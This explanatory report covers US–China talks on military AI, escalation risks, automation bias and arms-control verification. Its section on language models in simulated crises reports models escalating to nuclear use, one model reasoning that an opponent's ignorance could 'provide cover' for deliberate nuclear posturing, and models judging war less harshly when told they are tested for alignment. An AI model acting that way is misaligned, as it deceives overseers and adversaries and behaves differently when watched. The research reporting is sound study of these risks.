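# The limits of US–China cooperation on military AI, and how shallow expertise on each side adds to them

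## Background: military AI, the two governments and their talks

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both build it into their armed forces. They are also nuclear powers and military rivals in the western Pacific, where their ships and aircraft often meet and where they could go to war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Since November 2023 their leaders have talked several times about the dangers of AI. These talks have produced only a statement about human control of nuclear weapons, an intergovernmental dialogue, a planned channel for reporting AI incidents, and an understanding, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November 2026, that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI.

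### What military AI covers

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose. Much of it is used for office work, such as forecasting which engine parts will wear out or translating intercepted messages. Decision-support systems are used closer to the fighting. This software sorts information or proposes options to a commander, who still decides. Some weapons, once a person has switched them on, find and attack a target without another order. AI could also be used in nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communication links and procedures through which a state orders or withholds the use of its nuclear weapons.

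A well-known American example is the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the company Palantir. It gathers satellite images, drone video and other reports onto one map, marks possible targets, and helps staff officers match a target to an available weapon. Officers approve the strike, but much of what they know about it comes from the software.

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), displayed four-legged "robot wolves" at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Chinese state media say they can scout, carry supplies and shoot alongside infantry. China has not made public how much they can do without an operator. PLA writers call the kind of war they expect to fight with such equipment "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), in which AI shapes sensing and decisions as well as weapons.

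Military AI is hard to separate from civilian AI. A language model that summarizes contracts for a company can also summarize intelligence reports for a general staff, so an agreement about military AI could easily extend to civilian industry. Some Chinese scholars worry about this. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, collected expert views from May 2026, including those of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai. Cai wants the two governments to discuss AI in nuclear command and loss of control over autonomous systems, but warns against using "AI security" as an all-purpose reason to treat civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange as security matters.

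Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called all AI "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human, so a reader who knows that usage could badly misread the administration's documents. When Bessent speaks of military decisions that "SI makes", he means AI in general, including systems already in service.

### Who can commit each side

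In the United States, the president directs both the armed forces and diplomacy. The White House, with National Security Council staff, decides what the country will offer. The Department of War, as the administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, writes the rules under which the forces buy, test and use AI, and a promise about weapons changes little until the department turns it into orders. The State Department conducts the diplomacy and drafts texts. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but two presidents can issue a joint statement without it, so a joint statement is quick to produce and easy for the next president to drop.

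In 2026, however, the most visible American negotiator on AI has been Treasury Secretary Bessent. Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials on the weekend before the September summit. His counterpart that week was He Lifeng, a vice premier, according to CBS News' *Bessent meets with Chinese counterpart ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry placed the AI talks inside the two countries' economic and trade consultations, then in their eighth round. This was probably because the trade talks were already running, between officials who knew each other and had their leaders' confidence, although none of those officials commanded soldiers.

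The Chinese system keeps the People's Liberation Army (PLA) apart from the ministries that deal with foreigners. The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'* describes the PLA as a branch of the Chinese Communist Party, not of the state, under the command of Xi Jinping as chair of the Central Military Commission. The commission is the top command body for the PLA, the People's Armed Police and the militia, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. Formally, the party and the state each have a commission, but in practice the two function as a single institution, and Erickson (2009) wrote that the state commission merely approves what the party commission has decided.

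China's foreign and commerce ministries are under the State Council, the country's cabinet. They can negotiate, publish positions and announce results, but they cannot give the PLA orders, so they cannot promise on their own authority how it will use a weapon. The foreign ministry submitted a position paper on military uses of AI to a United Nations forum in December 2021. Such a paper is good evidence of what the leadership will let its diplomats say in public, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA has told its own units to do.

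The Ministry of National Defense does not run the forces. Erickson describes it as a body created specifically to deal with foreign counterparts. Its minister traditionally had a seat on the Central Military Commission, but Admiral Dong Jun, who became minister in December 2023, did not receive one at the party's plenum the following summer. Defense One's *Did China just demote its defense ministry?* (2024) treated this as an apparent demotion for the ministry and a possible complication for relations between the two militaries. An American defense secretary who meets his or her Chinese counterpart may therefore be talking to someone with far less power. The commission's own Office of International Military Cooperation manages the PLA's relations with foreign armed forces. Sbragia and Allen (2022) traced the office's development in *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy*.

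The commission once had seven members. On August 28, 2026, China removed two generals from the state commission after investigations into suspected serious violations of discipline and law, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). They were Zhang Youxia, Xi's second-in-command, whom US national security adviser Jake Sullivan had met in Beijing two years earlier, and Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the Joint Staff Department. Their removal left only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who also helps oversee discipline inside the military. Party leaders promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top governing body, in October, according to Wu's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

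Xi is the only person who clearly has the authority to commit the PLA to an agreement with a foreign government, and few senior officers remain beside him to work out what a promise about AI would require in practice. Outsiders cannot easily find out whom else he consults. *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, a study from the German research institute SWP, describes the PLA's decision-making as opaque and says this significantly hinders exchange with outsiders.

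### Official dialogue, unofficial dialogue and readouts

Official dialogue, or track one, takes place between governments. The delegates can speak for the state, within their authority and instructions, so they rarely say anything new. Unofficial dialogue, or track two, brings together scholars, former officials and retired officers. Because they cannot commit their governments, they are freer to test an idea or admit a worry.

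The line between official and unofficial talks is not always clear, especially in China, where many foreign-policy institutes belong to the state. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for a revival of the official dialogue on AI. The next month Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. By May the two presidents had agreed to restart official talks. No public evidence links that decision to either speaker, and aisafetychina notes that views like these do not reflect official policy, though they help shape the debate inside China.

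After an official meeting, each government normally publishes its own account, called a readout, and decides for itself what to leave out. Fox News (2026) reported that the White House readout of the May 2026 Beijing summit omitted Taiwan, the central issue in the Chinese readout.

After the September summit in Washington, the two sides' announcements differed on a smaller point, the name for the technology. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term instead of AI, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced the same dialogue and the same incident channel, but its *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout and does not mention a change of name.

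The two sides' accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ more. Bessent's account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), concerns military decisions. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military use. A point in both readouts is firmer than a point in only one. When one government's readout omits a point, the other's may still be accurate, but the first government has not publicly committed to it.

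### The official steps so far

- **November 2023, Woodside, California:** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that their governments will hold talks on AI.
- **May 2024, Geneva:** Officials meet for the only round of talks that follows from that agreement.
- **November 2024, Lima:** Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **May 2026, Beijing:** President Donald Trump and Xi agree to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
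- **September 2026, Washington:** Trump and Xi establish the dialogue and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents.
- **November 2026, Shenzhen:** Trump and Xi agree, by Bessent's account, that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI.

Two years passed between Geneva and Beijing, a period that aisafetychina describes as a freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. The Lima statement dates from that period. It came from the two presidents, as did the understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen. This fits how the two systems work, since the commanders of both armed forces are in the same room only when the leaders meet. It also makes progress depend on when summits are held. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, which would be their fourth meeting of the year.

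After the Beijing summit, the Chinese announcement of the dialogue gave no details of its scope, while Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful AI models out of the hands of non-state actors. Both governments face that danger, and they can discuss it without discussing their own forces. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, asked specialists in US–China technology relations about the summit. Its *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* introduces their answers by referring to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

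By November the agenda had grown. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent told an audience in New York the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology. The two governments are also working on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed in September to speed up this work, and listed it separately from the AI incident channel.

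Both governments have kept competing while they hold these talks. At the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department was further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, and afterwards Bessent argued that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". That may be true of the principle, but it is harder to believe of the details, because explaining how a person controls a weapon can require explaining how the weapon works.

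In his New York speech, Bessent said the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and added that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Better knowledge of the other side can reduce misunderstanding, but it may only make a conflict of interests plainer. How much the two governments can achieve depends on which of these obstacles they face. It also depends on what two rivals can agree on when each knows little about how the other thinks about these weapons, a question their summits have so far left open.

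## How military AI could cause a clash neither side wants

Unintended escalation gives both governments their clearest reason to cooperate. It occurs when a conflict starts or grows through error, accident or misreading, without either side choosing it. In deliberate escalation, a government uses more force because it expects to gain by doing so, or to lose more by holding back. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would be deliberate escalation, however much AI went into the planning. If a Chinese ship sank a harmless American drone because software had labelled it a weapon, and the two navies then exchanged fire, the escalation would be unintended.

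The captain of that ship does choose to fire, but in response to an attack that never happened. This matters for diplomacy because two governments that start fighting by mistake usually both gain from discovering the mistake quickly, while a government that plans to escalate can gain from its rival's confusion and has little reason to clear it up.

### Four ways it could start

When a machine malfunctions near a rival's forces, the rival can see what it did but has to guess why. If the rival mistakes an attack for a malfunction, it could lose a ship, so preparing for an attack may seem safer. That response then looks unprovoked to the machine's owners, who may not yet know that anything has failed. Automated air defenses have already killed people by mistake. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed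 three people, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The military's practice of relying on the automatic settings made the accidents more likely. The dead were airmen on the American side, so nobody mistook the shootings for the start of a war.

AI also shortens the time to decide. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven system to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). An opponent facing such a force also has to decide in minutes, and the easiest step to skip is checking the information with a second sensor or a call to headquarters. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, warns in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that on a fast enough battlefield an isolated incident could grow into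 a confrontation that is hard to contain. Qi also describes a nuclear version, in which AI helps one side find the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then fear losing them in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early. Such a launch would be deliberate, even though the other side might not have been planning an attack.

Officers may trust a machine's advice more than it deserves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Kahn and colleagues write that it can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Making the machine more accurate does not necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because they had stopped looking for mistakes.

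Finally, the data in a warning system may be false. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because an attack with so few missiles made no sense. AI adds new sources of error. Qi lists flawed training data, deepfakes, cyberattacks and deliberate manipulation. Software that merges many feeds into one picture can also hide that several apparent confirmations come from the same bad source. An officer in Petrov's position would then have less independent evidence to weigh against the alarm.

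### An uncrewed boat in the South China Sea

A hypothetical case shows how these problems can make each other worse. An American uncrewed patrol boat is following a programmed route in the South China Sea, eight nautical miles from the destroyer that controls it. A Chinese frigate is four nautical miles from the boat when a false satellite-navigation signal from an unknown source makes the boat's software calculate that it has drifted off its route. To correct the error, the software turns the boat straight toward the frigate and runs it at 30 knots, so it will reach the frigate in eight minutes.

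The Chinese captain sees a small, fast boat with nobody on deck, and it doesn't answer the radio. The frigate's decision-support system marks it as a probable attack because its course and speed resemble those of the explosive boats that Ukraine has used against Russian warships. The boat will be within a mile in six minutes, and to be safe the captain would have to fire before then.

The American commander sees nothing wrong with the boat. It reports the position that its receiver calculates, so the display shows it returning to its route. But the commander does notice that the frigate has turned and switched on the radar it uses to aim its weapons. That could mean an attack on the boat or on the destroyer.

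The Chinese captain cannot tell whether the boat is lost, attacking, or recording how the frigate's radars respond, and the American commander cannot tell whether the frigate is threatening or defending itself. Neither commander knows how much of the other side's behavior was ordered by a person. If the Americans discover the false signal, they may suspect China sent it.

Suppose the frigate sinks the boat. Nobody has died, which makes it easier for both governments to stop, although a captain will also be more willing to shoot at an empty boat. The greater danger comes in the next few minutes, when the destroyer's software may classify the gunfire as an attack and propose a response. Even if the shooting ends there, the American log will show the boat on its proper route and the Chinese log will show it heading for the frigate, so the two governments could publish contradictory accounts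 in good faith.

The error could have come to light in several places:

- **On the boat,** the software could compare the satellite position with other instruments and stop the engine when they disagree.
- **On the destroyer,** an operator could compare the boat's reported position with its position on the ship's own radar, see the gap, and warn the frigate on an open radio channel.
- **On the frigate,** the captain could change course and watch. An attacker would probably follow, while a boat steering for a fixed point would not.
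- **Between the governments,** a channel for AI incidents could help the two sides compare what they know.

Qi proposes using such a channel only to establish whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and leaving blame for later. Each side would quickly send a few facts, including the time, the area affected, any signs of spoofing and the steps it has taken to contain the problem. In this case the exchange would almost certainly come too late to prevent the first shot, but it might prevent a second. Rules for encounters at sea can help the captains talk sooner, provided the Americans know their boat is lost.

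### How people treat a machine's advice

Much depends on how readily the captain accepts the software's label. The most relevant evidence comes from survey experiments in which Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, about 1,000 in each, to identify aircraft. The countries included the United States and China, though the Chinese participants were recruited only in cities. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

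Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Some of the changes were corrections, so the figures measure how much people relied on AI rather than how often it misled them.

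In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their errors with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%, but these totals include trials in which the advice was right. In trials where it was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, according to the study's statistical model. The cadets did much better, but they still accepted about one wrong label in twelve.

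The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' caution is sensible, but it protects them only if what they are told about the testing is accurate.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which the study calls algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it includes people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer. Students taking a 12-minute survey are also a rough guide to how officers would act on a ship's bridge, and neither study tested Chinese officers.

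Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used a scenario closer to a naval crisis in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds and put them in 48 teams to advise an American president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. A US carrier group faces many small Chinese maritime militia vessels near Taiwan. The teams first recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of their advice, it misfires, and Chinese militia members are killed or wounded. The teams must then respond to a China that wants either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

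The teams' advice varied significantly with China's posture, but not with what the researchers told them about the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. The teams learned China's posture from their briefing, whereas a real government would have to infer it within hours from ship movements and official statements. The experiment therefore leaves out the uncertainty that makes an accident dangerous, but it suggests that experts would act on their reading of China's intentions, whether or not that reading was correct.

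### How language models behave in simulated crises

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate whole teams in the same game, running 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. All three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also let the AI weapon select targets more often. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so these models were a poor substitute for a group of people with differing views.

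In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave five models full control of invented countries. In each simulation, one model ran eight countries for 14 days and chose daily from 27 actions. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial conflict, and in some runs escalation jumped sharply from one day to the next. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and about 0.2% of its actions were nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none, while the rate was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found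 similar behavior in 12 newer models in 2025, and that nobody yet has a method for verifying that a model will not escalate catastrophically.

A user can reduce a model's tendency to escalate quite easily. Elbaum and Panter reran the peaceful scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Its average escalation score fell by 57% when they instructed it to think through ways to de-escalate before acting, and by 48% when they reduced the randomness of its output. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But their evidence comes from one model and ten runs per setting, and the model still escalated somewhat in every version. If adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions can halve escalation, a careless instruction might also increase it.

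*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the study that deals most directly with accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action had been changed learned that it was an accident. The records therefore show both what a model chose and what happened, which historians can seldom establish as clearly for a real crisis.

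Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Most of the escalation was still deliberate, because GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Accidents could only make actions more aggressive, so the games did not test what happens when a weapon fails harmlessly.

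After one accidental escalation, one of the models, Claude, reasoned that its opponent's ignorance might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A navy that has lost control of a boat could also be tempted to leave its rival guessing, and an incident channel helps little if a government prefers not to explain.

Payne also found that time pressure had a strong effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of all games, and no model chose any of the eight options to make a concession.

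*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) makes these numbers less alarming. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the set-up probably explains much of the difference. Payne gave the models an opponent, something to win and many turns in which to cross the nuclear threshold, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice.

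The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and for the escalation questions the five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of those questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see how much the answers varied.

Small changes in wording can also affect how willing a model is to start a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate that willingness from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered every model's score and cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it. A model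 could therefore look more peaceful in a safety test than it would be in use.

The language of the prompt may have a similar effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a nuclear crisis game in which only the language changes. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Jensen and colleagues wrote all their own questions in English, but PLA staff would presumably write theirs in Chinese.

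None of these results estimates the probability of war. Most of the simulations have a language model act as a national leader, and Payne, who calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", says nobody proposes giving a model that job. The military software in use today mostly sorts sensor data or advises staff, and much of it does not use a language model. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a system that adds instructions, documents and tools to a language model may behave differently from the model alone and needs separate testing. Outsiders cannot run such tests on Maven or the PLA's systems, but the experiments give both militaries good reason to run them, with repeated questions and varied wording.

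### Could AI make miscalculation less likely?

Some of the same researchers give reasons to expect AI to prevent mistakes. Elbaum and Panter point out that a model can read far more than a person, and faster, and can propose ideas without human emotion. Qi expects AI to improve sensing and the processing of intelligence. Models also make it easy to rehearse crises, and Payne suggests using them to play thousands of games, as long as researchers first establish where the models do and do not reason like people.

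The best historical example is from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification, when trusting it would have saved the passengers. Kahn and colleagues also take the cadets' results as a sign that training can reduce automation bias, though their study cannot prove that training caused the difference.

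The crew of the Vincennes misidentified an aircraft, which is a factual error that a sensor can correct. The frigate captain in the South China Sea already knows the boat's position and speed, but not why it is on that course. Better cameras would help with that only indirectly, for instance by showing that the boat carries no explosives. AI is therefore more likely to prevent mistaken identity than to establish what a rival intends.

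Better sensing can also frighten the other side. A system that tracks a fishing boat more accurately makes an encounter safer, but the same technology could help find missile launchers and submarines. Qi thinks AI could weaken nuclear deterrence in this way. One side may see its better sensors as a safeguard, while its rival sees them as preparation for a first strike.

The risk of a clash also depends heavily on how commanders use the time they save. If software identifies a contact in one minute instead of five, the captain has four more minutes to check it. According to Kahn and colleagues, the faster process helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period in the war against Iran. A military at war wants that speed, but in a peacetime encounter a captain can spend the four minutes on the radio. This is much easier if the captain has some confidence that the other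 ship is not using the same time to aim.

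## Which kinds of cooperation are possible

The two navies could try to build that confidence in three ways. Arms control would limit the weapons that a state may have or use. Rules of conduct would govern how crews behave when they meet, without limiting their weapons. Confidence-building measures would require less than either. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce opacity and help rivals communicate. Examples include a hotline and advance notice of a missile test.

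Lonergan classes the AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September as confidence-building measures. They do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between the two countries, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

### Three tests for an agreement

These kinds of agreement differ in whether they limit what a military can do, whether each side can check that the other complies, and what happens after a breach. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow, a day apart, that differ greatly in these ways.

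The SALT interim agreement of May 26, 1972, was arms control. It froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range ballistic missiles. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the counting. A government that suspected cheating could complain to a joint commission and, if that failed, withdraw and build more missiles.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 25, 1972, set rules of conduct for American and Soviet warships, which had harassed each other for years. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to stay clear of each other's formations, to signal their intentions when maneuvering close together, and not to aim guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Neither navy gave up a ship or a weapon. They didn't need inspectors,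 because the other ship's crew could see a violation at once and film it. The agreement contained no penalties. Each navy sent its complaints through the naval attachés, and officers from both sides reviewed the year's incidents at an annual meeting.

The rules did not end the harassment. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. But both navies kept the agreement, probably because a captain gained little by breaking it and could expect the same treatment in return.

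Similar rules could cover uncrewed boats, since a frigate's crew would still see when one came too close. Complaints would be harder to settle, though, because the navies would first have to find out whether anyone had chosen the maneuver. With a crewed ship, they could usually assume that the captain had chosen it and argue about whether it was justified.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum where the two governments could discuss such questions. They draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. The forum would not limit any capability. Each government could check whether the other attended and answered questions, but not whether the answers were complete. If one side withheld information, the other could only complain or stop attending.

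Governments can easily join or leave a forum like this. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such a dialogue when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The maritime talks were regular and narrow in scope, so how much each government values them probably matters most.

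### The case that nobody can verify limits on military AI

An agreement that did limit military AI would have to meet a harder requirement, verification. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia, argues that any deal that constrained China's AI would be "impossible to verify". McGuire does not explain why, but the usual argument has four premises.

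A country cannot tell from outside what software a rival's weapons run. A satellite can count missile silos, but two identical drones can carry different code, so that one waits for an operator's order to fire and the other does not. The usual response is to regulate behavior that a rival can observe. If a rule requires uncrewed boats to stay a mile away from foreign warships, the other side can see whether a boat complies, whatever its code. The two governments could also require such boats to broadcast that they have no crew. Rules like these work for encounters at sea and in the air, where the other side is watching, but not inside a headquarters, where no outsider can tell whether an officer studied a proposed target for ten minutes or approved it in ten seconds.

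Military AI overlaps with civilian AI, but an agreement can spare ordinary companies by banning a use instead of the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows companies to make many chemicals that could also go into weapons, as long as the purpose is peaceful, and inspectors visit their plants. Those inspectors can measure how much of a chemical is in a tank and ask where the rest went, whereas an army can copy a civilian model without removing anything from the company's servers.

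The third premise is that an update can change a system after an inspector has left. To address part of this problem, each side could hand over a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could later compare it with the software on a weapon without reading the program. They would still need access to the weapon and a way to know that it was running the copy they had checked. A more modest approach is to check the testing procedure. Both militaries could promise to retest a system after every major update. That promise would not go out of date with each version, though an outsider would have to take most of the testing on trust.

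Secrecy is the most difficult of the four. Showing a rival how a weapon recognizes targets would also show it how to fool the weapon. Governments already keep less sensitive information secret. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an American executive order of June 2026 set up a process for testing the most advanced models for hacking ability, and the test will be classified because the threshold for concern could reveal what American cyber forces can do. Washington is very unlikely to share such a test with Beijing.

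Even help with safety can strengthen a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites a Cold War success, the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Knowing about such locks made a rival's weapons safer without making them more destructive. Many AI safety techniques, however, also make a model more capable. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give dangerous answers, but also more useful for almost everything else.

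The two sides could avoid some of these problems by exchanging testing methods without sharing the results. An American officer could explain that the navy tests its uncrewed boats against false satellite signals without saying which boats failed. The Chinese navy might then adopt the same test, which would make an accident in the South China Sea less likely even if no one verified that the navy was using it.

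Another approach is to monitor the computing hardware instead of inspecting the software. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of specialized chips, in data centers that are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, and researchers have proposed ways for chips to record how a developer used them. These methods could help check compliance with a limit on the largest models, but would not help much with drones, whose software needs far less computing power.

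The two countries would also struggle to agree on numerical limits. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, so China would probably refuse it. An equal ceiling would force the United States to give up most of its lead.

None of these methods would catch every violation, but arms control has never required that. Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union for the Reagan administration, held that verification was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Satellites met that standard for missile silos, which take years to build, but a military could change the targeting software on hundreds of drones overnight. Difficulty of verification is therefore a strong objection to a ban on particular kinds of targeting software,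 but a weak one to rules about how close a drone may come to a foreign ship.

States can still agree to limits that they cannot check, but the record is discouraging where states gain by cheating. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. The pledge on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima carries less of this risk. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it unwise to let AI decide on nuclear use, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so. On that reading, neither side has much reason to cheat, but the pledge also did little to change what either would have done anyway.

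### What the two governments have signed

Neither government has accepted a treaty specifically about military AI. They have had several chances to endorse non-binding texts, most of them at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Launched it | Did not endorse |
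| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Political Declaration is the American attempt to set rules of conduct for military AI. Among other things, it calls on states to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, says that 54 other countries support the declaration.

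Sources disagree about whether China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague. News reports from February 2023 named it among the countries that did, but *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn, does not count it among the endorsers of the text from either earlier summit. China did refuse to endorse the Seoul text. According to Just Security, it objected mainly to wording about human involvement in decisions on nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

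China may have accepted the Lima statement but not the Seoul text because of the difference in wording. The Seoul text applied human control to every action critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision, which could include warning systems and communications, while the Lima statement applies it only to the decision itself. China may also have been more willing to agree to this wording with Biden, in exchange for a successful meeting, than at a conference.

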